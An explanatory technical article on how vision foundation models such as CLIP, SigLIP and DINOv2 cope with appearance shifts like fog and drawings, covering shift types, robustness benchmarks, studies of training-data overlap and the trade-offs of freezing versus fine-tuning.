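# Adapting visual foundation models when images change in appearance but the task keeps its meaning

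## What changes in the image and what stays fixed in the task

A visual foundation model is a large vision model that its developers pretrain once, on a very broad collection of images, and that many other people then reuse for their own tasks. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes the appeal as generalization across tasks and domains through "a single, reusable model". A car maker and a mapping company, for example, can both start from the same weights. Both will eventually give the model images that look unlike most of its pretraining data, such as foggy scenes, night streets, images from a new camera with a noisier sensor, or drawings instead of photographs. The task usually stays the same. A driving system must still label a pedestrian in fog as a pedestrian. The engineering problem is to get that label right when the image has changed, and to keep getting it right for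 months or years, without changing what the label covers.

### Three ways the data can change

Let $x$ stand for an image and $y$ for its correct label. The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ gives how often each pairing of image and label turns up in the place where the model works, and it splits into factors in two ways:

$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$$

The survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the kinds of shift by which factor changes.

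An appearance shift changes the distribution of images, $p(x)$, but not the distribution of labels given an image, $p(y \mid x)$. Most papers call it covariate shift. In the survey's driving example, a model trained in clear weather is deployed in fog or snow, where the classes are the same but look different.

A change of meaning, usually called concept shift in the literature, is a change in $p(y \mid x)$, so that the same image now needs a different label. Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift*, describe a driving system whose operator at first puts several kinds of road vehicle under one label, "vehicle", and later splits them into passenger, commercial and emergency vehicles because each calls for a different action. After the split, "vehicle" is no longer the correct label for a photograph of an ambulance, although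 the photograph has not changed. Lamaakal and colleagues prove that such a change can be impossible to detect from unlabelled images. The survey's own example, a road surface that counts as safe when dry and unsafe when wet, is less clean because wet asphalt usually looks different from dry asphalt, so the image changes too.

Label shift is a change in $p(y)$, the frequency of each class, while $p(x \mid y)$, the appearance of each class, stays the same. In driving video, it can occur without any change in weather or place. For example, a car that follows a lorry for ten minutes records thousands of frames with a lorry in the middle. Maharana and colleagues point out that the same objects dominate consecutive frames in driving, which violates the common assumption in this literature that test images arrive well mixed.

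These categories are tidier than the world. By Bayes's rule,

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},$$

so a change in class frequencies also changes the right odds for an ambiguous image. A dark upright shape at the roadside is more likely to be a pedestrian in a shopping street than on a motorway. For a sharp photograph of a pedestrian the point is academic, since no other label is plausible at any class frequency. For dark, blurred and foggy images it matters a good deal. The definitions also take for granted that the list of classes covers whatever turns up. A kangaroo in front of a model that has no kangaroo class is a separate problem, which the survey sets aside.

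### Where a model keeps the meaning of its labels

Every visual foundation model contains an encoder, a network that turns an image into one or more vectors (lists of numbers called features or embeddings). A separate component, which differs between families of models, links these vectors to words such as "pedestrian".

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced OpenAI's CLIP, which has one encoder for images and one for text. Training on pairs of images and captions from the web pulls the vectors of an image and its own caption together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To classify an image, a user writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." and the text encoder turns each description into a vector, called a text prototype. The image gets the label of the nearest prototype. Researchers call this zero-shot classification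 because it needs no labelled example images for the task. The prototypes serve as the classifier's weights, so an operator can change the task by changing the words. The new words may not pick out the right images, however. Lamaakal and colleagues warn that a revised description specifies what a concept should mean without showing which visual boundary has to move.

SigLIP, from Google DeepMind, keeps CLIP's two encoders but changes the training objective. CLIP's objective compares each image with all the captions in the same training batch. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaces this with a separate yes-or-no prediction of whether each image and caption belong together. The model computes the prediction by passing $t\,(x \cdot y) + b$ through a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Here $x$ and $y$ are the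 image and text vectors, scaled to length one, and the scale $t$ and offset $b$ are learned in training. The change was meant to improve efficiency, and it improved accuracy most at batch sizes below about 16,000. The difference from CLIP mostly disappears in classification. According to *BiCLIP* (2026), users of SigLIP typically turn its scores into class probabilities with CLIP's formula, and $b$ cancels out because it is the same for every class. The text prototype again represents the meaning of the label.

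Meta's DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images alone, so their encoders come without class names. *DINOv2* (2023) evaluates its encoder by freezing it and training a linear classifier on top with labelled images. This classifier, the head, holds one weight vector $w_k$ for each class $k$ and scores an image with features $z$ as $w_k \cdot z + b_k$. CLIP scores images in much the same way, but its class vectors come from words instead of labelled examples. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the largest DINOv2 model labels 86.5% of images correctly with a head on frozen features and 88.5% when the encoder is trained too, so nearly all of the ability is already in the frozen encoder. Image-only models can also get class vectors from words. *dinov3.seg* (2026) builds on dino.txt, a method that makes this possible by training a text encoder to match a frozen DINO encoder.

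In segmentation, the model has to label every pixel. The encoder cuts the image into patches and returns a vector for each, so a 512 by 512 image with 16-pixel patches gives 1,024 vectors. A decoder turns this grid of vectors into a map of classes, and it is the part of the model that defines the classes. It can be as simple as one linear layer. *SegDINO* (2025) uses a slightly richer decoder. It takes features from several layers of a frozen DINOv3 encoder, brings them to a common resolution, joins them, and trains only a light decoder on the result. Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) also has a mask decoder, but it outlines objects without naming them, so another component has to supply the names.

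Two things can therefore change in all these models. Fog changes the image's vector, while a revised taxonomy should change the class vectors or the decoder. An adaptation method that handles fog by changing the class vectors may get more images right, but it also changes the system's only record of what its labels mean.

### How fog produces a wrong label

CLIP makes the mechanism easy to follow in numbers. With $f_I(x)$ for the vector of image $x$, $t_y$ for the text prototype of class $y$ and $K$ for the number of classes, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, write the prediction as

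$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(f_I(x), t_y)/\gamma\big)}{\sum_{y'=1}^{K} \exp\big(\cos(f_I(x), t_{y'})/\gamma\big)}$$

The cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The temperature $\gamma$ controls how much small differences in cosine change the probabilities. CLIP learns its temperature during pretraining, subject to a minimum of 0.01.

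This example uses three classes at that floor, with invented cosines. On a clear day, the image of a pedestrian has cosines of 0.28, 0.24 and 0.20 with the prototypes for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car". Dividing by 0.01 gives 28, 24 and 20. Only the differences between these numbers affect the probabilities, so we can subtract 28 from each before taking exponentials, which gives 1, 0.0183 and 0.0003. Dividing each by their sum, 1.0187, gives the probabilities. In fog, the cosine with "pedestrian" drops to 0.23 while the other two stay the same.

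| Class | Cosine, clear | Probability, clear | Cosine, fog | Probability, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.28 | 0.982 | 0.23 | 0.265 |
| Cyclist | 0.24 | 0.018 | 0.24 | 0.721 |
| Car | 0.20 | 0.000 | 0.20 | 0.013 |

The model now predicts "cyclist", with a probability of 0.721, only because one cosine fell by 0.05. The text prototypes, the meaning of "pedestrian" and the person in the road are all unchanged.

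At a temperature of 0.01, every 0.01 of difference between two cosines multiplies the odds between the two classes by $e$, about 2.7, so even this small change is decisive. The pedestrian's lead of 0.04 gave it odds of about 55 to 1, and a deficit of 0.01 turns them into 2.7 to 1 against. Fog does damage when it pushes the image vector away from one prototype more than from its rivals. If it lowered all three cosines equally, by 0.05 for example, the probabilities would be the same as on the clear day.

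### The standard tests and what they measure

Most tests of appearance shift are variations on ImageNet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 synthetic corruptions, including noise, blur, snow, fog and compression artefacts, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Each corrupted image keeps the label of the clean photograph, so ImageNet-C comes close to a pure appearance shift. This is less true at the highest severity, which *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for a different purpose, leaves out because the damage often hides the object. If no human could find the dog under the noise, the label "dog" describes only the original photograph, and $p(y \mid x)$ is no longer quite fixed.

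ImageNet-V2 is a different sort of test because it was designed to match the original dataset. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new images by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could, yet the models they tested still lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, accuracy returned almost exactly to its original level. A slightly harder selection of ordinary photographs is therefore enough to cause a double-digit drop in accuracy, even without fog or a new camera.

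ImageNet-A consists of 7,500 real photographs that *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) kept because the common classifier ResNet-50 misclassified them. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures from the nature site iNaturalist, only 8,925 passed this filter. ImageNet-R shows ImageNet classes as paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch shows them as drawings. DomainNet has 345 object classes in six styles, from photographs to clip art and quick line drawings, so a researcher can train on some styles and test on another. For driving, the usual pair is Cityscapes, which contains daytime street scenes in fair weather with a label for every pixel, and ACDC, which has the same classes in fog, rain, snow and at night.

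The basic score for image classification is accuracy, the share of test images whose top-ranked label is correct. Error is 100% minus accuracy. Huang and colleagues measured a mid-sized CLIP model without adaptation and found an accuracy of 66.7% on ImageNet, 60.9% on ImageNet-V2, 47.9% on ImageNet-A, 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch and 25.5% on ImageNet-C, averaged over corruptions. On ImageNet-R it reached 74.0%, more than on ImageNet itself. ImageNet-R covers only 200 of the 1,000 classes, which leaves fewer ways to be wrong, so the higher score does not mean that paintings are easier to classify than photographs.

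ImageNet-C needs extra care, because many papers report it as mean corruption error. For a corruption $c$, with $E_{s,c}$ for a model's error at severity $s$, Hendrycks and Dietterich define

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

and average over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012, keeps the hardest corruptions from swamping the rest. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, meaning that its errors under corruption are on average about three quarters of AlexNet's. Part of that advantage has nothing to do with corruption, since ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on clean images. When Hendrycks and Dietterich subtracted each network's clean error first, the progress from AlexNet to ResNet all but vanished. There is a plainer trap as well. The 25.5 for CLIP above is an accuracy, where higher is better. *DINOv2* gives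 its largest model 28.2 on ImageNet-C, and that is an error score, where lower is better. The two numbers look like near neighbours and describe very different performance.

Researchers score segmentation with mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The IoU for one class is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct map assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. If a pedestrian covers 100 pixels and the model marks 80, of which 60 are right, the intersection is 60, the union is 120, and the score is 0.5. Researchers pool the pixels of the whole test set, compute the IoU for each class and take the mean over classes. A linear layer on frozen DINOv2 features scores 71.3 out of 100 on Cityscapes. Averaging over classes keeps road and sky, which fill most of the picture, from dominating the score, but it can still hide failure on a single class. Cityscapes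 has 19 classes, so a model that lost every pedestrian and kept the rest intact would drop by at most 5.3 points.

### When the model changes and what data it sees

Maharana and colleagues distinguish four similarly named research settings by whether the model is adapted before or during deployment and by what data is available for adapting it. A domain here is a set of images with a similar look, such as photos taken on clear days or in fog.

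| Setting | When the model changes | Data it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalization | Before deployment, then frozen | Labelled images from several source domains |
| Domain adaptation | Before deployment, then frozen | Labelled source images plus unlabelled images from the target domain |
| Test-time adaptation | During use | Unlabelled test images from one target domain, no source data |
| Continual test-time adaptation | During use, along the whole stream | Unlabelled test images from a sequence of domains, with no notice of when one ends |

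Domain generalization prepares a car's vision model for fog by training it on as many kinds of weather as the maker can label, in the hope that fog falls within their range. Domain adaptation requires footage of fog before launch, though the footage doesn't need labels. It also requires the original training data, which privacy rules or the size of the dataset can make unavailable. Both methods produce a frozen model, and Maharana and colleagues object that such a model cannot recover if conditions go beyond what its makers anticipated.

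Test-time adaptation drops the foresight and works with whatever arrives. In its classic form, each batch of test images $x_t$ produces one small change to the weights $\theta$:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^{t} - \alpha \nabla_{\theta} \mathcal{L}(x_t; \theta^{t})$$

The update starts from the source model, which is the model as deployed, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. In supervised training, the loss $\mathcal{L}$ would compare predictions with correct labels. No labels are available during use, so $\mathcal{L}$ has to be a substitute, often a measure of how uncertain the model's predictions are. In fog, for example, the formula is applied in the same way whether or not this substitute reflects how accurate the predictions are.

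Some methods adapt episodically. They restart from the source model for each image, so a bad update spoils only one prediction. Online methods keep their updates from one image to the next. Continual test-time adaptation is online adaptation in which conditions change during the stream, for example from fog to rain to night, without any signal to the model. The changes can be abrupt or, as in the long-stream benchmark CCC, blend gradually.

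Adaptation also doesn't have to change the model's weights. Huang and colleagues sort the methods for CLIP by what they update. Some update weights or other trainable parameters, and others update only a memory of earlier test images. A third group updates nothing and only computes the current prediction differently, for instance by pooling the predictions for several crops of one image.

Researchers disagree about how much of a model should change after pretraining. The most conservative would change nothing, arguing that broad pretraining already covers most changes of appearance and that a fixed model cannot drift. Others would train a small part, such as a prompt or a head, before deployment and then freeze everything, so that the model in use is the one that engineers tested. A third group would keep updating the weights during use, arguing that nobody can collect images from every condition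 in advance and that the incoming images are the best evidence of the current one. A fourth group would keep the weights fixed and adapt only the prediction, by using a memory beside the model or reading its output differently.

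## The case for leaving the pretrained model unchanged

The first argument for leaving a pretrained model unchanged is the size of its training set. CLIP learned from 400 million pairs of images and captions, and DINOv2 from 142 million images. Collections that large include night scenes, rain, cartoons and pictures from many different cameras. If they also include plenty of fog, a foggy street differs little from what the model has already seen, so there is little need to adapt it.

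The other attraction is that test results stay valid. A frozen model gives the same answer to the same image on every day of its life. Suppose engineers measure its accuracy $a_c$ in each condition $c$, such as clear weather or fog, and let $p(c)$ be the share of images that come from that condition in use. The overall accuracy is

$$A = \sum_c p(c)\,a_c$$

With fixed weights, the model's accuracy $a_c$ under each condition $c$ stays as measured, and only the share of images from each condition changes. A model that gets 95% right in clear weather and 80% in fog averages 93.5% when a tenth of the images are foggy and 87.5% when half are. The operator can calculate the second figure before winter without a new test. If the model updates itself during use, the values $a_c$ change too, and the test report no longer describes the model in use. This argument covers only tested conditions and assumes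 that next winter's fog looks like the fog in the test set. Fixing the weights also doesn't improve the 80% accuracy in fog, which may be too low for the task.

Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues argue in *The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that broad pretraining has not removed the need for continual learning, in which a model keeps learning as new data arrive. They reason that a model with fixed parameters reflects the world at the time of training and becomes outdated. Much of their discussion concerns language models, which learn facts that later change. The look of a pedestrian in fog doesn't become outdated in the same way, so how well an unchanged model handles appearance shift depends a lot on how much variation in appearance it learned during pretraining.

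### Separating robustness from accuracy

Accuracy on shifted images is a poor guide to robustness, because a better model usually does better on all images, shifted or not. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on a shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift, while the first loses 5.

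Their solution was to compare each model with what its standard accuracy predicts. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 78 of which had ordinary training with no attempt at robustness. When they plotted the shifted accuracy of these 78 against their standard accuracy, on axes scaled by the logit function $\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the points fell close to a straight line. That line gives a baseline $\beta(x)$, the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with standard accuracy $x$. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its height above the line:

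$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test. If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically reach 68% under the shift, and those with 90% typically reach 80% (both baselines are invented), then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4 points.

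A change to a model can raise $\rho$ while lowering both accuracies, so a high $\rho$ is not enough to make a model useful. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the gain in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ that a change brings.

Most of the techniques tested had no effective robustness on natural shifts, meaning new, unmodified images from other sources. Only training on more diverse data helped on several of these shifts, and the gains were very small. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of the usual 1,000 gained 2.1 points, and several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5. More data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million of Google's images scored −0.23.

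Robustness gains became much larger with CLIP in 2021. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* compared zero-shot CLIP models with ImageNet models on seven natural shifts. CLIP reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and shifted accuracy by up to 75%. Higher ImageNet accuracy could not explain this, because the best zero-shot CLIP model scored about the same on ImageNet as a ResNet-101, which was much less robust. Fitting a classifier to ImageNet's labels on top of CLIP's features removed most of the advantage. The unadapted model was therefore the most robust, and the argument for leaving such models unchanged began with this result.

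### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness: the size of the training set, its diversity, the use of language in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive objective that pulls matching images and text together.

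Earlier evidence gave grounds to dismiss dataset size as the source of effective robustness. Training on a random subset of the same images lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness.

To isolate the effect of language, they recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They then trained one network on these images and their text, using CLIP's method, and another as an ordinary classifier on the same images with class labels. Both networks fell on roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP, so captions added no robustness when the images were the same.

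The reverse experiment used YFCC-15M, a more varied collection of about 15 million captioned Flickr images. CLIP training on this collection does produce robust models. Fang and colleagues pretrained a network on the images alone, then trained it as a classifier on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name. The classifier reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on all the images and captions reached 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two models had about the same effective robustness.

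Varying the prompts across more than a hundred combinations changed accuracy a good deal but added no real robustness, and contrastive training on ImageNet images added little or none. The remaining candidate explanation was the diversity of the training images. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) likewise reports that zero-shot models are robust when pretrained on any of six broad collections, but not when pretrained on captioned ImageNet images.

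This is an argument by elimination, and it leaves "diversity" vague. A collection could be diverse because its photographs cover more places and lighting conditions, or because it contains more drawings, and the difference matters when the model is used on a new kind of image.

A model can evidently learn robustness from a teacher without seeing the diverse images that the teacher needed. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) trained networks called Proteus on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, with DINOv2 models as teachers. The large version scored 59.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and 73.9% on ImageNet-R, against 59.4% and 74.6% for a DINOv2 model of the same size.

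### What a change of pretraining does by itself

If pretraining is the source of robustness, replacing the model should help more than tinkering with it. CLIP and SigLIP allow a rough check. Both come in a version with the same mid-sized image encoder, ViT-B/16, and two benchmarks of adaptation methods have published their zero-shot scores before any adaptation. The CLIP figures come from Huang and colleagues' benchmark and the SigLIP figures from Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress?*

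| Test set | CLIP, from Huang and colleagues (%) | SigLIP, from Sheng and colleagues (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 66.72 | 75.69 | +8.97 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 60.86 | 68.43 | +7.57 |
| ImageNet-R | 73.98 | 89.30 | +15.32 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 46.08 | 66.57 | +20.49 |
| ImageNet-A | 47.87 | 45.05 | −2.82 |

SigLIP leads CLIP by more than twice as much on Sketch as on ImageNet. CLIP scores 20.6 points lower on drawings than on photographs, while SigLIP scores only 9.1 points lower. SigLIP has no lead on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A.

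The comparison needs care because the two teams used separate code and may have prepared images or worded prompts differently. Sheng and colleagues fixed the prompt to "a photo of a [CLASS]" because differences in checkpoints, prompts and protocols make published scores hard to compare. Such differences could easily produce a 2.8-point gap on ImageNet-A, but they are much less likely to produce a gap of 20 points.

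The table also doesn't show which part of the pretraining was responsible. SigLIP differs from CLIP in its objective and training images, and probably trained for longer. Zhai and colleagues trained their scaled-up models on 40 billion examples, counting repeats, while CLIP's training covered 12.8 billion.

Most of the figures for newer models come from their developers. Siméoni and colleagues report that DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed from odd angles against unusual backgrounds. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, DINOv3 scores higher than SigLIP 2 and slightly lower than Meta's Perception Encoder (PE), which, like SigLIP 2, learns from captions. It has the best ImageNet-C score of the models they compared. *SigLIP 2* (2025) attributes the model's improvement over SigLIP in zero-shot classification to additional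 training objectives combined with automatic selection of training data.

DINOv3's scores depend on a linear head trained on ImageNet's labels, so "unchanged" describes the encoder and not the whole classifier.

The figures for DINOv2 have had an independent check. The Proteus comparison tested its smallest model again and got scores within about one point of the developers' on all four robustness sets. It also shows how much robustness depends on size:

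| DINOv2 model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | Sketch (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-C (error score, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 81.2 | 53.4 | 40.2 | 34.1 | 54.3 |
| Base | 83.4 | 63.9 | 50.5 | 55.5 | 42.8 |
| Large | 86.3 | 74.6 | 59.4 | 71.4 | 31.4 |

The large model is 5 points more accurate than the small one on ImageNet and 37 points more accurate on ImageNet-A. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use a frozen model in a car or drone, where the computer may only have room for a small one. Validating on ordinary photographs would make the small model look nearly as good as the large one.

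The best model also depends on the shift. *DINOv2* reports that a very large open version of CLIP scores 87.8% on ImageNet-R and 66.4% on ImageNet-Sketch, well above the large DINOv2 model. On ImageNet-C, however, that CLIP model has an error score of 45.3, compared with 31.4 for DINOv2. An operator who expects drawings may therefore need a different encoder from one who expects sensor noise.

### Whether the training data already contained the test styles

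The main objection to all these results is that the tests may no longer measure what they were built to measure. ImageNet-Sketch is hard for a network trained on ImageNet, which has few drawings, but the web has many. A model trained on web data may do well on sketches because its training data included them, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it would handle a style missing from that data.

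In 2021, OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* checked for a crude form of this problem by searching CLIP's training data for copies of test images from 35 datasets. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the copies rarely changed a dataset's overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. But the objection also covers training images that share a test image's subject and style without being copies.

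Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, studied these close matches between training and test images. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and measured the similarity of two images as the cosine between their CLIP vectors. They had good reason to suspect that close matches raised CLIP's accuracy. CLIP labelled only 35% of sketches correctly when their nearest training image had a similarity of 0.38, but up to 69% when the training data contained a near-identical picture.

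Their experiment set ImageNet as the standard for how similar training images were allowed to be:

1. They reduced LAION to about 200 million images by removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training images.
2. For each image in ImageNet-Sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set.
3. They deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the test image than that one.
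4. They trained a new CLIP model from scratch on what remained.

Retraining CLIP without 8.3 million images that closely resembled the Sketch test images lowered its accuracy on Sketch from 50.21% to 44.78%, a relative loss of 10.8%. The same procedure for ImageNet-R removed 5.7 million images and lowered accuracy by 4.8%. An ordinary ImageNet model that matches the retrained CLIP on standard photographs would be expected to score only about 14% on Sketch, so the retrained CLIP still had an effective robustness of about 30 points. Training images that closely resemble the test images therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's performance.

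The team acknowledged a limitation of this procedure. When the test image was a sketch of a dog, it removed similar sketches of dogs from the training data but left sketches of cats and chairs, so the model still had plenty of chances to learn what drawings look like.

A year later, an overlapping group closed this gap by removing the whole style from the training data (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*). They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, where a rendition is a sketch, painting or graphic with flat or simplified texture. They then trained classifiers on these labels to sort the rest, using a threshold at which 98% of the images accepted as natural were natural. This gave them 57 million natural images, and they trained CLIP from scratch on those alone. For comparison, they trained it on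 57 million random LAION images, and on a mixture in which renditions replaced 13 million of the natural images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs with renditions.

| Training images (57 million in each case) | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.72 | 17.81 |
| Random LAION images | 36.99 | 39.58 |
| Natural images with 13 million renditions swapped in | 38.97 | 40.78 |

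Without renditions in training, the model's accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, although its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than that of a model trained on randomly selected images. Putting renditions back into training restored the lost accuracy. As the training set grew from 4 to 57 million images, models trained only on natural images stayed at about 0.4 times the accuracy of models trained on randomly selected images on most rendition sets. This doesn't suggest that scale alone would close the gap, though nobody has run the experiment at the size of OpenAI's CLIP.

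The two sets of numbers are compatible. When the second team examined the images that remained after the earlier pruning, they found that at least 6.4% of them, around 11 million, were still renditions. CLIP seems to need many examples of a style, but it does not need an image closely resembling each test image. The earlier conclusion that CLIP had learned features general enough to handle large changes of style because its training data was large and diverse no longer holds.

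There is still some evidence for leaving pretrained models unchanged. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trained CLIP models on controlled mixtures of styles, in some cases leaving out the test style completely. Models trained on diverse styles generalized better than models trained almost entirely on natural images. Training on paintings and clip art can therefore help a model with an unfamiliar kind of drawing, though much less than training on that kind of drawing would.

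This objection matters in practice when a deployment produces images that are not found on the web, such as those from a new type of sensor. An operator who needs a model to work on drawings has no reason to mind that its training data included drawings, and the same is true of fog. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect their result to hold for other kinds of shift, but they tested only renditions, and their natural images could include photographs taken in any weather.

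Zero-shot CLIP reached 88% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, which is worse than a simple logistic regression on the raw pixels. CLIP's developers searched the training data and found almost no similar images. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls the hope that a large enough dataset will cover everything "a naive assumption".

### Corrupted images

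The unchanged model's clearest limit is on ImageNet-C, where Huang and colleagues' CLIP model scores 25.51%, compared with 66.72% on ImageNet. Its accuracy drops 41.2 points under these corruptions, compared with an average of 9.5 points under the four natural shifts in the same benchmark.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) also found that CLIP models had better effective robustness than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts but generally did no better on the rest of the benchmark. Before CLIP, Taori and colleagues had found that robustness to synthetic changes is a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Pretraining on images that include paintings and embroidery does not necessarily make a model robust to sensor noise.

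*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that Bao and colleagues found that corruption makes CLIP's image vectors bunch together. As the corruption gets worse, the differences both between and within classes shrink. CLIP classifies images by small differences between cosines, so this leaves smaller differences for telling a pedestrian from a cyclist. The review also describes a test of 84 CLIP models under ten corruptions, in which sensitivity to blur depended strongly on the encoder's architecture.

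Engineers can look for such weaknesses before deployment. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) tests CLIP and DINOv2 by comparing an image's vector before and after an edit such as JPEG compression. The test requires no labels, so a company could run it on footage from a new camera. The result is only a warning sign, because a large change in the vector can leave the predicted label the same and a small change can alter it.

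The 25.51% score is limited evidence against frozen models because it comes from one mid-sized CLIP model from 2021, tested on artificial damage that includes levels rarely met on a road. DINOv3 handles corruption better with its encoder unchanged, and adapting the CLIP model during use recovered only a few points in Huang and colleagues' benchmark. But an operator can switch to a stronger encoder only if one exists that handles the condition and fits on the device. Otherwise, a frozen model will keep making the same mistakes for as long as the condition lasts.

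## The case for adapting once before deployment and then freezing

An operator often knows before launch where an unchanged model will fail. A car maker can film in fog and pay people to label the footage, and a park service can label a few thousand pictures from its own wildlife cameras. People who favour adapting before deployment would have engineers train the model on these images, test the new version in every condition for which they have labelled images, and freeze it before launch. The test report then stays valid, as it does for an untouched model.

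The gain from adapting can be large when a task lies far from the pretraining data. In iWildCam, a model has to name the animal in pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, including cameras at places missing from its training set. The usual score is macro-F1, which combines missed animals and false alarms into one number per species, then averages over species so that rare animals count as much as common ones. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues, 2025) reports that a mid-sized CLIP model scored 12.7 zero-shot on the unfamiliar cameras and 36.4 after training on labelled pictures from other cameras.

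On DomainNet, the same treatment lowered accuracy. CLIP was trained on one style, such as sketches, and tested on three others. Averaged over the choice of training style, its accuracy fell from 70.1% zero-shot to 61.5%. Much of the research on adapting before deployment is about getting the iWildCam gain without the DomainNet loss.

### How training on some images spoils others

Ordinary fine-tuning continues to train every weight in the encoder and the head on labelled images from the task, while linear probing trains only the head. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on ten shifts. On images like those in training, fine-tuning had an average accuracy of 85.1%, compared with 82.9% for linear probing. On the shifted images, fine-tuning averaged 59.3% and linear probing 66.2%. For a CLIP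 model trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-R, fine-tuning was 18 points less accurate than linear probing.

Their explanation comes from a linear model. The encoder is a matrix $B$, the head is a vector $v$, and the prediction for an image $x$ is $v^\top B x$. With the training images as the rows of $X$ and their correct outputs in $Y$, the squared error has the gradient

$$\nabla_B \lVert XB^\top v - Y\rVert^2 = 2\,v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X$$

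Because of the final factor $X$, every change to the encoder is a combination of training images. If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every training image, so that $Xu = 0$, the encoder's response $Bu$ keeps its pretrained value while the responses to the training images change. The head then fits the changed features and no longer suits the unchanged ones.

To see the size of the effect, suppose an image consists of two numbers, the strength of a pedestrian's outline in clear weather and its strength in fog, and the correct output is twice whichever is present. Pretraining has produced a single feature that gives both numbers a weight of 1. All the labelled images show clear weather, and the head starts at 0.

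| | Weight on clear outline | Weight on foggy outline | Head | Output, clear | Output, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.60 | 1 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |

In fine-tuning, the clear-weather weight $b$ and the head $v$ grow together. With very small steps, $b^2 - v^2$ keeps its starting value of 1, and training stops when $bv = 2$, which gives $b \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. Both methods fit the clear images perfectly. But because $b$ grew during fine-tuning, $v$ stopped short of the value of 2 required for the fog weight.

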